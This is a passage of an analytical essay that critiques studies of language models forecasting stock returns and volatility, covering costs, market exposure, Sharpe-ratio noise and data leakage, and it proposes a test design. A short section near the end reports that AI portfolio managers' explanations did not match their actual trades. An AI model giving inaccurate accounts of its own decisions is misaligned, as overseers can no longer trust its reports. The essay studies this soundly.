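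It seemed to do much better when Valeyre and Aboura gave it smoothed returns. Each smoothed value is the day's return plus a fraction of the previous smoothed value:

$$\hat r_{d+1} = 0.3\,\hat r_d + r_{d+1}$$

Chronos forecasts the left-hand side, and subtracting $0.3\,\hat r_d$ from that forecast gives a forecast of the next day's return. With one method of removing the common factors, the Sharpe ratio before costs rose to 3.17, which would be very high for any fund.

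The result comes from the subtraction, though. If Chronos always forecast zero, the final forecast would be $-0.3\,\hat r_d$, which is a bet against whatever has just gone up. This short-term reversal strategy had a Sharpe ratio of about 4 on the same data, higher than Chronos's 3.17. Valeyre and Aboura acknowledge this, and add that a trading cost of 3 basis points would have turned Chronos's profit into a loss. Further training on stock returns brought Chronos roughly level with the reversal strategy.

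They suspect that Chronos learned to expect trends from its training data, where a warm day usually follows another warm day. GPT-4o made the same mistake in the Forcerank contests, although it learned from entirely different material. Volatility persists as temperatures do, which may be why models like Chronos have had more success forecasting it. In Brini's test, one of these models beat HAR on most of 50 assets.

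General language models may add little to forecasting systems. Risk.net's *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, describes research at two American universities in which forecasting systems did just as well after the researchers removed the language model. The article also quotes Alexander Denev, whose firm found that ChatGPT and specialised models from Google and Amazon all made very large errors in forecasting inflation. Denev isn't neutral, because his firm sells inflation forecasts from a simpler model. But BlackRock, the asset manager, also tried forecasting with language models, and has since put more of its effort into models that update themselves as new data arrive.

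## Why can a correct detection have no trading value?

Even if a model forecasts a few per cent better than GARCH, a trader still has to turn its forecast into a position, pay for the trade, and do better than someone who held the index.

### A warning without a direction

Take the simplest possible trade, a bet on whether the index will rise or fall tomorrow. Let p be the chance that the trader gets the direction right, m the average size of the move, and c the cost of getting in and out. The trader gains m when right, loses m when wrong, and pays c either way:

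$$\text{expected profit} = pm - (1-p)m - c = (2p-1)\,m - c$$

Suppose the average move is 60 basis points, which is roughly what the S&P 500 managed in 2024, and the cost is 5. The profit is zero when

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2m} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{5}{120} = 54.2\%$$

Being right 54% of the time would be a remarkable record for daily index returns, and it would lose a little money.

A volatility forecast helps estimate m, the size of the move, but not p, the chance of getting its direction right. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that tomorrow's move will average 120 basis points. For a trader with no view on direction, p is 50%, so the first term is zero and the expected result is a loss of 5 basis points, the same as on a quiet day.

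The warning does help somebody who already has some skill at direction. A trader who is right 53% of the time loses 1.4 basis points per trade when moves average 60, and makes 2.2 when they average 120. Trading only on the turbulent days would therefore turn a losing signal into a profitable one, provided that costs stay at 5 basis points. (They tend to rise when markets are turbulent.)

The formula also assumes that the trader is as likely to be right about large moves as small ones. A trader might be right on the 60% of days when the index moves 40 basis points and wrong on the 40% when it moves 90. The average move is still 60 basis points, so the formula predicts a profit of 7 basis points per trade, but the trader actually loses 17. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the moves, so a study that reports only accuracy hasn't tested whether its forecasts make money.

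### What option prices already include

A trader can bet on volatility without picking a direction by buying a call and a put with the same strike. This combination, called a straddle, pays out whichever way the asset's price moves, but it makes a profit only if the payout exceeds what the trader paid for it.

If a fund trades at $500 and option prices imply volatility of 15% a year, the Black–Scholes formula prices a straddle that expires tomorrow at about $3.77. Tomorrow's move will also average $3.77 if volatility is in fact 15%, so a trader who correctly forecasts 15% breaks even on average, before trading costs. If the trader correctly forecasts 18% while option prices still imply 15%, the average payout is $4.52 and the average gain is 75 cents. If option prices also imply 18%, that gain disappears. Index options also tend to cost somewhat more than later moves justify, because investors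 pay extra for protection, so the gain from a forecast must exceed that margin too.

To make money from options, then, a model needs information about volatility that option prices don't already include. Some evidence suggests that gamma exposure contains little such information. *GEX Backtest* (Dobrowolski, 2026) tested it on 1,972 days of SPY data from 2018 to 2026, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Gamma exposure seemed to work on its own, but it added little after controlling for the VIX and the volatility implied by SPY options. Dobrowolski's firm, FlashAlpha, sells options data, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. The result also fits Maurer's finding that dealer gamma helped to forecast overnight jumps only in calm markets.

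*Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* uses a similar idea to explain why its detections stopped making money. Dealers have to hedge whether or not other traders know about it, so the effect on volatility persists. But other traders do know about the effect, and they compete until the profit is gone. The paper calls this a "weakly efficient market", in which the constraints are easy to identify but already priced in.

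This explanation is coherent and may be true of dealer hedging in general, but a detection with no information in it would also earn nothing. If options were more expensive on flagged days and the market then moved more, the signal was real and the market had priced it in. The paper doesn't compare its detections with option prices, and the earlier study's figures suggest that the predicted behaviour was no more common on flagged days than on other days.

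### When costs are larger than the edge

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a forecast that seems to be real but isn't worth trading. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of headlines about 56 large American companies. Its ratings had a small but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.021 (t = 2.5) with the next day's returns, measured from the first opening price after the headline appeared. But the ratings changed so quickly that a portfolio of the top-rated stocks would have replaced 82% of its holdings every day. A cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the gap in returns between the best-rated and worst-rated groups.

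BlindTrade, the system that ranks anonymised S&P 500 stocks, has the same problem, but worse. Jeon and Lee tried the obvious strategy of putting equal amounts into the 20 highest-scoring stocks each day. Turnover was 139% of the portfolio per day. A fully invested fund can't sell more than 100% of its holdings, so this figure must count both purchases and sales, which means the strategy replaced about 70% of its holdings daily. At 10 basis points per dollar traded, that costs 0.139% a day, or about 35% a year. The Sharpe ratio after costs was −1.17.

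The stock score had a correlation of 0.015 and needed a second system to limit how often it led to trades. The full system uses a trained program to decide how much of each stock to hold, and the program learned to trade far less. In a simplified version, turnover fell to 1.7% a day, which costs less than half a per cent a year, and the Sharpe ratio rose to 1.08. The full version reached a ratio of 1.40. Jeon and Lee say this component mainly manages costs and doesn't generate the signal.

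Trading costs also complicate one of their checks for leakage. When they shuffled the scores among stocks, the Sharpe ratio of the top-20 strategy dropped further, from −1.17 to −1.48, which they take as a sign that the original scores contained real information. But if they reshuffled every day, the strategy would have picked 20 stocks at random from about 500 and replaced about 96% of its holdings each time. The extra trading would cost another 13% a year. For a portfolio with volatility between 25% and 43%, that cost alone would lower the Sharpe ratio by 0.3 to 0.5, so it could explain the drop of 0.31 even if the original scores had no predictive value.

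Something similar may have happened in KTD-FIN, the benchmark that hides the names of Chinese stocks. Zhu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 through ten periods of about 43 trading days, with and without names and dates. Its median return was −0.4% with them and −1.4% without them. Trading costs, rather than the loss of memories that names and dates would trigger, may explain most of this difference. The masked model traded more than three times as much, and the extra trading would cost about 0.9 percentage points per period at the benchmark's rates.

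### Returns that come from holding the market

A portfolio of stocks goes up when the market does. If a trader buys stocks based on a pattern that a model detected and makes 20% in a year when the index makes 25%, the trader would have earned more from an index fund, at lower cost.

In KTD-FIN's main test, Zhu and colleagues let ten models trade the blinded market for 548 trading days, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The CSI300 index gained 36.9% over that time. Five of the ten models beat it, and the best made 85.3%, which is all a leaderboard would normally report.

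To find out where the returns came from, the researchers ran a regression across all the stocks on each day:

$$r_{i,t} = f_{0,t} + \sum_{k} x_{i,k,t-1}\,\lambda_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The left-hand side is the return of stock i on day t. The first term, f₀, is the return that all stocks shared that day. Each x measures how strongly the stock has one of nine general characteristics, or styles, such as high volatility or strong gains over the past year, and is calculated only from data before day t. Each λ is the extra return that day for stocks one standard deviation above average in the corresponding style. The rest of the return, ε, is specific to the stock.

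The same split works for a portfolio. Suppose the common return is 0.5% on some day, and volatile stocks earn an extra 0.2% for each standard deviation of volatility above average. A fully invested portfolio that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in volatility, and average in the other styles, should return 0.5% + 1.5 × 0.2% = 0.8%. If it returned only 0.7%, its selection alpha for the day is −0.1%. The portfolio went up, but the individual stocks the model chose returned less than expected for stocks of their kind.

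Here are the results for all ten models. Total returns are medians over several runs. The other columns are averages over runs and seem to be sums of daily returns without compounding, so a row's parts don't add up to its total return.

| Model | Total return | Common return | Styles | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
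| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| *CSI300 index* | *+36.9%* | | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

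Nine of the ten models have negative selection alpha, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, is effectively at zero (+0.2). Every model gained from the market and from its style exposures, including the one that lost a quarter of its money. As a group, the models leaned towards volatile stocks that had recently been moving, which did well in this period.

The selection figures probably make the models' choices look slightly worse than they were. The totals behind these figures are consistent with returns after trading costs, so selection alpha seems to include those costs. GLM-5.1 traded about 100 times the value of its portfolio each year. At 5 basis points on purchases and 15 on sales, its fees came to roughly 22 percentage points over the whole test, about a third of its shortfall. Costs were about 7 points each for Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.7, so their choices may have added a little value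 before costs. Traders keep only the returns left after costs, but a model that picks badly needs a different remedy from one that picks acceptably and trades too much.

I think the style column could reflect some skill, but a single 27-month period can't show it. A model that correctly predicts that volatile stocks will do well, and buys them, has made a forecast, even though the regression attributes the return to style rather than selection. But an investor could also have bought the same exposure by following a simple rule.

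Simple rules and conventional models did well in this market. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 forecasting models on older Chinese data, using nine standard price and volume measures, and let them trade in the same simulator. Fourteen beat the index, compared with five of the ten language models. The best trained model returned 86.6%, just ahead of Qwen3.6-Plus. The trained models' median return was about 55%, compared with 39% for the language models. The paper doesn't report selection alpha for the trained models, so their gains may also have come largely from styles. But the comparison does show that a 60% return was possible in this period without a language model.

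Wang found a similar result in American stocks. Six models traded 56 large companies through the crash of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rise of 2026. They were given headlines as well as prices, with names and dates shown in some runs and hidden in others. None of 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha after a similar adjustment for market and style exposure. That exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

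A non-significant alpha in any single run is weak evidence that the model had no skill, because a year of data is only enough to detect an alpha of about 14% a year or more. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, and it was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to +0.1%). Wang also replaced each stock that a model traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected from no skill.

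In 2022, all six models lost less on average than the S&P 500 fund when they traded blind, but they had less than half of their money in stocks, so the smaller losses don't necessarily show good judgment.

### The fading profits in Regan and Xie's study

In Regan and Xie's single-day study, the detection rate rose from 68.2% to 73.6% through 2024, while the "net alpha" from trading on the detections fell from 16 basis points to zero. (A chart and the conclusion of the same paper show a fall from +21 to −1 basis points.) The follow-up also reports that the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.8 to 0.1, and calls the pattern "detection-alpha orthogonality", meaning that detection and profit are unrelated.

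Both papers treat the divergence between detection and profit as a strength, and the follow-up calls it "not a limitation but a feature". They argue that if the model had been looking for profitable patterns, its detections should have faded along with the profits. The detections did not fade, so they conclude that the model must have been identifying the mechanism itself.

A steady detection rate while profits fell doesn't show that the model understood dealer hedging. A program that always answered yes would have a constant rate, and one that answered yes at random 71.5% of the time would have a fairly steady one. With 159 to 192 tests per quarter, the random program's quarterly rate would typically differ from its average by three or four percentage points by chance, and none of the model's quarterly rates strayed further than that. The neutral prompt also left out what the strategy had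 earned, so falling profits could not have changed the model's answers, whether or not it understood dealer hedging.

Detection rose and profit fell in every quarter, which is a perfect negative rank correlation. Four points are too few to draw conclusions from, but they certainly don't show that the two are unrelated, so "orthogonality" is an odd word for these numbers.

The fading profits also have a more ordinary explanation. Regan and Xie define alpha as the strategy's return minus the return from buying and holding, minus 5 basis points for costs. But in each quarter, the reported net alpha is exactly the average return minus 5 basis points, so they don't seem to have subtracted the return from buying and holding. For that return, the last column below uses the steady daily gain that would have produced the S&P 500's actual rise in each quarter.

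| Quarter of 2024 | Detection rate | Average return (bp) | Reported net alpha (bp) | S&P 500's daily gain (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68.2% | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Second | 70.5% | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 72.8% | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Fourth | 73.6% | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The strategy did well when the market did well. The index's gain fell from about 10% in the first quarter to 2% in the fourth, and the strategy's returns fell by a similar proportion. Subtracting both the market's gain and the costs leaves about 0, −2, −6 and −3 basis points for the four quarters. On these figures, the strategy had no alpha in any quarter.

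This reading depends on details that are missing from the papers, mainly what the strategy bought and how long it held each position. The comparison makes most sense if the strategy usually held SPY for a day at a time. If it held positions for longer, the market's contribution to each trade would be larger and the strategy would look worse. If it often bet on falls, its resemblance to the market would be a coincidence.

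### How noisy a Sharpe ratio is

Even without the market's help, a fall from 1.8 to 0.1 may be nothing but chance. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how accurately one can measure this ratio. *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) gives his approximate standard error as

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}SR^2}{T}}$$

where T is the number of returns and SR is the Sharpe ratio over one period, here one day. An annual ratio of 1.8 is only about 0.11 per day, so the term with SR² hardly matters and the daily standard error is close to 1/√T. Annualising multiplies it by √252, which gives √(252/T). The result is a rule that is easy to remember: the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is one divided by the square root of the number of years.

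A quarter is 0.25 years, so the standard error of its Sharpe ratio is 1/√0.25 = 2. The first-quarter figure is therefore 1.8 give or take 2, and the fourth-quarter figure is 0.1 give or take 2. The standard error of the difference between them is nearly 3. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio had been the same all year, a gap of at least 1.7 between those quarters would still occur more than half of the time, so the "collapse" for which both papers offer explanations may not have happened.

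The rule assumes that one day's return does little to predict the next, and Lo warns that the usual ways of annualising can go wrong when this assumption fails. But the rule matches what people find in practice. Wang's runs lasted about a year each, and their 95% intervals had a median width of 3.9, almost exactly what a standard error of 1 implies. Even ten years of returns are barely enough for a firm answer. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives an interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the American stock market's ratio from 2011 to 2020. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five common mistakes, the first of which is reporting the ratio without its statistical significance.

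BlindTrade's headline result has this weakness. Jeon and Lee report a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 ± 0.22 for the first seven months of 2025, against 0.64 for SPY. The 0.22 is the spread over 20 versions of the system that differ only in the random numbers used in training. All 20 traded the same stocks on the same 145 days, so the spread measures luck in training but not luck in the market, which is usually the bigger problem. By the rule above, 145 days give a standard error of about 1.3 and a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 4.0.

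Comparing the system with SPY over the same days removes some of the noise, because both rise and fall with the market. If their daily returns had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8, and the observed difference is 0.76. Jeon and Lee stress that all 20 versions beat SPY, but the versions make much the same bets, so their results are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Their test of the language model's contribution has the same flaw. It gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the drop in the Sharpe ratio without the agents' output, but that calculation also assumes the 20 versions are independent.

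In an appendix, Jeon and Lee report a longer test, for which they retrained the system on data up to 2023 and ran it over 397 days from January 2024 to August 2025. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.69, compared with 1.06 for SPY and 1.69 for a simple rule that bought the 20 stocks with the best mix of momentum and low volatility. The system trailed SPY badly in 2024 and beat it in 2025, which Jeon and Lee interpret as a strength in volatile markets and a weakness in rising ones. They could be right, but they have only one example of each kind of market, and a system with no edge over SPY would also be expected to beat it in some years and trail it in others.

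### Is detection useful for managing risk?

The remaining defence is that the detections were meant to indicate risk, not to make a profit. *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* presents its output this way and suggests using it to set exposure limits. It also suggests that dealers could hedge more often near expiry dates when the model detects a persistent positive regime, and that risk managers could use the output to sort past periods when they design stress tests.

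A correct detection can help manage risk even if nobody could have made money from it. A bank that knows tomorrow will be turbulent can hold smaller positions or more capital. The absence of trading profits therefore neither refutes nor supports the claim that detection is useful for risk management. That claim needs separate evidence, and what evidence there is doesn't look promising.

A detection helps a risk manager or an option trader only if it contains information about volatility that option prices don't. Otherwise, the risk manager can get the same information from the VIX, which is public and doesn't require a language model.

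A warning also has to switch off sometimes. In the multi-year run, the model flagged all 486 of the 30-day windows in 2024 and 2025. A desk that tightened its limits on every flag would simply have had tighter limits for two years. The advice about positive regimes has the opposite problem, since all the regimes that the model reported in its full-year run on 2024 were negative. And because flagged days in the single-day data had narrower trading ranges than the rest, a desk that cut its positions on every flag would have done so on what were, if anything, the calmer days. (Sorting past periods for a stress test needs no forecast, but a few lines of code can do the sorting.)

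To test whether a language model's flag helps with risk management, a desk should first forecast the next day's losses with its usual volatility model and the VIX, then add the flag and see whether the forecasts improve on new data. Losses should exceed the one-in-a-hundred estimate on about 1% of days, both when the flag is raised and when it isn't, and the estimates should be no larger than needed to meet that rate.

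If the desk changes its positions in response to flags, a second comparison is needed, with a desk that holds the same average position every day. Suppose the model flags 70% of days and the desk halves its positions on those days. Its average position is then 65% of normal. Its losses will almost certainly shrink, but so would those of a desk that ignored the model and held 65% every day. Only the difference between the two desks' results can be credited to the model.

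One of Wang's experiments shows why that matters. GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine stocks and index funds under four sensible-sounding risk rules, such as selling anything that had fallen 8% and keeping 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain. The rules reduced the portfolio's largest fall from a peak by 8.0 percentage points on average, while a prompt that only told the model to keep 30% in cash at all times reduced it by 12.7 points. The comparison rests on six pairs of runs and isn't exact, because the cash rule also kept somewhat more money out of stocks. Still, without the cash-only test, the four rules would have looked like skilful risk management.

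## What experiment would settle whether a model has found a predictive signal?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model can use dealers' gamma to forecast how volatile SPY will be the next trading day. The researcher should choose the outcome, the prompt and the analysis before collecting any forecasts. A researcher who makes any of these choices afterwards can pick whatever happened to work.

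### An outcome that a simple rule can't predict

The day's volatility is fairly easy to measure. The researcher squares the return from each five minutes of trading, adds up the squares to get the realised variance, and takes the square root.

Turning this into a question with a meaningful score is harder. *MM-FinEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasting, reports that most models score above 90% for "directional accuracy" on volatility but only 40% to 60% on returns. The high volatility scores may be nearly automatic. If a forecast counts as correct whenever it has the same sign as the outcome, every positive volatility forecast passes, because volatility can't be negative.

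A better question is whether the day's volatility will be above a simple rule's median forecast. For the rule, the researcher fits HAR to several years of older data, with the volatility implied by option prices as an extra input, and then freezes its weights. Each morning, the language model estimates the probability that volatility will be above the forecast. It should be above on about half of all days, in both calm and turbulent markets. Knowing that volatility tends to cluster won't help the model, because the rule already accounts for that.

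The test still has to cover both quiet and turbulent markets, since Maurer found that gamma helped forecast overnight jumps only in quiet ones. The plan could require at least 50 days of each and set the boundary between them in advance.

The snapshot itself needs only seven numbers:

- average volatility over the past day, week and month
- the volatility implied by option prices
- the dividing line
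- the price divided by the flip
- gamma exposure divided by the fund's usual daily trading volume

The researcher divides the first five by SPY's average volatility over the past year. The prompt contains no names, dates or dollar prices. Three averages give the model the information HAR uses, without the sequence of daily returns that could identify the date.

### Keeping tomorrow's data out of the prompt

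The model should make its forecast shortly before the market opens, because the final count of a day's open interest usually arrives before trading starts the next morning. A backtest that pairs the count with that day's close uses data that nobody had at the close.

Small timing errors like this can create an entire trading signal. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when the test held back each headline until its publication time and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed.

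Wang also built a check that the researcher could use. The software replaces all data after a chosen moment with random numbers and rebuilds the earlier prompts. If any character changes, the prompt contained information from the future. The check caught all 48 leaks Wang planted, but only when the chosen moments fell on days when the model made a decision. With moments spread evenly through the year, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

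The researcher then publishes the prompt, the code, the exact version of the model and the planned number of days. The paper on *OracleProto*, a system for testing forecasts of past events (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), lists other things to fix in advance, including the limit on the model's steps and the program that reads its answers. Even then, a rerun may not give identical results. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different answers at a temperature of zero, because of how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations. So the researcher should plan to run each prompt, say, five times, score the average answer and store every reply.

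### Finding days the model can't remember

The test needs trading days after the model's training cutoff, and the best models have the fewest. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on new biomedical studies, lists developers' published cutoffs. The last column below shows the number of US trading days from the end of the stated month or date to 4 December 2026.

| Model | Published cutoff | Trading days since |
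|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | about 110 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | about 150 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | about 230 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | about 300 |

Some developers don't publish a training cutoff. For several such models, Qu and Chen (2026) used the release date instead in *CLQT*, a benchmark for AI portfolio managers. This works if the researcher uses a fixed version, since a model can't have learned from text written after its release. With an open-weight model such as Qwen3.8 27B, the researcher can also keep a copy and run it for years after a company would have retired a hosted model.

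The strictest version of the study counts only days after the plan is public, because the researcher knows what happened in the earlier months and may have chosen a prompt that happens to work for those months.

Researchers can check that the cutoff holds with a recall probe like the one Gao and colleagues used for share prices, asking the model whether the fund's volatility was high or low on a given test date. The probe needs many questions. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how stocks had moved over particular 20-day periods, its guesses had a rank correlation with the actual moves of 0.69 for 2022 and 0.25 after its cutoff. The 0.25 isn't significantly different from zero, but its 95% interval runs up to 0.55, so the result doesn't rule out substantial recall.

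In a separate re-identification probe, the model guesses the asset and date behind each anonymised snapshot, and its accuracy is compared with that of shuffled guesses. Correct guesses don't undermine results from days after the cutoff, but they are a reason not to extend the test to older days, which will be tempting with only 110 new ones.

If the researcher does use older days, Gao and colleagues offer a way to look for memory in the results. They fit a regression of this form:

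$$\text{outcome} = a + b\,(\text{forecast}) + c\,(\text{recall}) + d\,(\text{forecast} \times \text{recall})$$

A positive d means forecasts work better where the model remembers more, which is a sign of contamination. Positive values appeared in forecasts of both stock returns and companies' capital spending. The test requires the probabilities behind the model's answers, which many commercial models don't provide.

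Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is less reliable, even with other models as controls. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) used this method on programming problems and estimated a significantly negative effect of memory for GPT-5, which would mean that having seen the problems lowered its scores. The paper attributes this result to the control models, whose scores had changed over time in a different way from GPT-5's.

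The model should also have no web access. Ma and colleagues let four models search the web while answering 300 questions about past events. The models scored 13 to 16 points higher with a date filter alone than with a date filter and screening of each page's contents. That gap exceeds the 11 points between the best and worst of 27 model configurations in the main test. Some of the gain was legitimate, because the screening also removed harmless pages, but the scores alone don't show how much. Even after screening, 1.37% of results revealed something that happened later.

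### Why ask for a probability?

OracleProto asks for an answer without a probability, so a model that is barely leaning towards "yes" gets the same score as one that is certain. Probabilities allow a finer measure, the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (p_t - y_t)^2$$

Here p is the forecast probability that volatility will be above the line, and y is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 50% every day scores 0.25. A model that outputs 70% every day and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. If the same model output 100% each time, it would score 0.30, which is worse than forecasting 50% every day.

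Scoring a model's probabilities can also shorten the test by years. Suppose the model has real information on one day in ten, gives a probability of 70% on those days, and is right 70% of the time. On all other days it gives 50%. Its overall accuracy is 52%, which would take about 4,900 days to distinguish from guessing. With the Brier score it would take about 1,700, because the days with a 50% forecast don't affect the comparison.

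The model should also give a forecast of volatility itself, for comparison with the statistical rules. A suitable score is QLIKE, which compares the realised variance v with the forecast variance h:

$$\text{QLIKE} = \frac{v}{h} - \ln\frac{v}{h} - 1$$

A perfect forecast scores zero. Forecasting twice the true variance scores 0.19, and forecasting half of it scores 0.31, so the penalty is larger for underestimating risk. Because the score depends on the ratio of true variance to forecast variance, a few volatile days can't dominate it as they dominate squared error.

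To decide whether the language model beats a rival, the researcher subtracts the model's score from the rival's on each day and tests whether the average difference d̄ is zero. This is the Diebold–Mariano test:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega / n}}$$

The term ω̂ is the variance of the daily differences, adjusted for any tendency of good and bad days to come in runs. A DM beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In an invented example where the average gain in QLIKE is 0.01, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 and no runs, 300 days give a DM of 1.7. An 80% chance of a significant result would take about 780 days. A pilot would supply real inputs. The plan has to name either the Brier score or QLIKE as the main score, because otherwise the researcher has two chances to get a significant result.

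### What the controls would show

| Control | What changes | Expected result if the model uses a real gamma signal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled outcomes | Forecasts meet outcomes from other months | The advantage disappears |
| Swapped gamma | Gamma figures trade places between days with similar recent volatility | The score gets worse |
| Reversed signs | Negative gamma becomes positive, and vice versa | The score gets worse |
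| Synthetic market, no signal | Volatility doesn't depend on gamma | No better than saying 50% |
| Synthetic market, planted signal | Volatility is higher when gamma is negative | Better than saying 50% |
| Names and date restored | The prompt says "SPY" and gives the date | Little change |
| Statistical model | A regression gets the same seven numbers | The language model still scores better |

Scoring the forecasts against shuffled outcomes mainly tests the researcher's software. It also shows how often a score this good occurs by luck, provided the shuffle moves whole blocks of days to preserve any runs. As in Jeon and Lee's study, passing this test doesn't show where the information came from.

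A more specific test is to give each day the gamma figures from another, equally turbulent day. If the score stays the same, the model's success does not depend on dealers.

The price is normally above the flip when gamma is positive, so in the reversed-sign control the researcher also has to invert the ratio of price to flip, turning 1.03 into 0.97, to keep the snapshot consistent. If the reversed version scores better than the real one, the snapshot contains a signal but the model uses it backwards. This could happen with SPY, because the standard formula may have the sign of dealers' positions wrong.

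In a synthetic market, such as Chen and Glasserman's simulated order book, the researcher knows whether a signal exists. A researcher can use a GARCH formula to generate thousands of days of realistic volatility and attach a gamma figure to each day. In one version the gamma figures are random, and in the other volatility is 20% higher whenever gamma is negative. The model will probably predict larger moves on negative-gamma days in both versions, because that is the textbook relationship. The random version shows how much this assumption harms the forecasts when it is false. The other version shows whether the study could detect an effect of that size. Without that check, a null result on real data means very little.

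A single snapshot can't teach the model anything about an unfamiliar market. To test whether the model can learn from numbers, the researcher could add a market where negative gamma lowers volatility and put 50 past days with their outcomes in the prompt. A model that keeps applying the textbook rule that negative gamma raises volatility will score worse than one that follows the examples.

If restoring the name and date improves forecasts for older days, the model may be remembering what happened. On new days, which it can't remember, the date may still help legitimately. For example, the Federal Reserve announces its meetings long in advance, so a model that knows the schedule has good reason to expect larger price moves on the afternoon of a meeting.

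The regression matters most for anyone deciding whether to use the model. It should learn from the same older data as HAR and then stay frozen. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. Over 36 months, a language model's rankings of investment styles had an average monthly rank correlation of 0.131 with the styles' returns, and the average was positive in each of the three years. A simple program that looks up similar past months averaged 0.070 with the same information. But the program's median was slightly higher (0.161 against 0.154), and a permutation test gave the language model a p-value of 0.11. The language model may have found a signal, but three years of data weren't enough to tell.

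### Why a good explanation isn't enough

Regan and Xie treat the model's written account of dealer hedging as evidence that it understands the market, but the study proposed here would give very little weight to a model's explanations.

A model may explain its behaviour inaccurately. Qu and Chen compared AI portfolio managers' written analysis with their later purchases and found that the purchases systematically failed to follow the analysis. This mismatch appeared in a year-long backtest and again in four weeks of live trading with simulated money.

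A model's stated reason may also be accurate and still not support its forecast. In Wang's tests, agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, and they did favour stocks with good news. When Wang gave each stock another company's headlines, the agents' returns fell by 2.2 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +1.1, while their individual decisions did slightly better, if anything. Removing the headlines altogether made almost no difference to returns, so the news hadn't helped the agents.

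Explanations are still worth collecting because they suggest what to test. If the model writes that volatility will rise because gamma is strongly negative, the researcher can change only the gamma figure and run the forecast again. If the forecast doesn't change, the explanation was wrong. Even if the explanation passes this test, the researcher still needs the Brier score to measure how good the forecast is.

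### How many days would it take?

Take the simplest version, in which the researcher counts how often the model is on the right side of the line. To tell a true accuracy of p from 50%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the study needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For p = 0.52, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.02 gives 70, and 70² is 4,900.

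| True accuracy | Independent days needed | Time with one asset |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 19 years |
| 55% | 780 | 3 years |
| 60% | 190 | 9 months |

If a model's edge over chance is half as large, detecting it takes roughly four times as many days. The 110 days available for Claude Opus 5.5 would be enough to reliably detect an accuracy of about 63%, and the 300 days for Qwen3.8 27B would be enough to detect about 58%. Either accuracy would be astonishing for the direction of returns, and neither is very likely for volatility measured against a good statistical forecast. The forecast windows must also not overlap.

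The obvious way to speed this up is to forecast many assets on the same day. How much it helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the model's successes on different assets. N assets are then worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred stocks are worth 4.8, which brings the 19 years down to about four. Adding another nine hundred hardly changes anything, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or five. With ρ = 0.05, a hundred assets are worth about 17, and the study takes 14 months.

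For volatility, ρ could be quite high. A surprise announcement pushes nearly every stock's volatility above its forecast on the same afternoon, so a model that leaned towards "above" that morning will score well on nearly all of them. Funds that track bonds, gold, oil and currencies would add more independent evidence than another hundred American shares. To avoid counting one event as a hundred successes, the researcher should average the score differences over all assets each day and run the Diebold–Mariano test on the daily averages.

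### Trying many prompts and models

Most researchers try more than one prompt. Testing five models with ten prompts and three definitions of volatility gives 150 combinations. Even if no combination has any skill, on average seven or eight will be significant at the 5% level.

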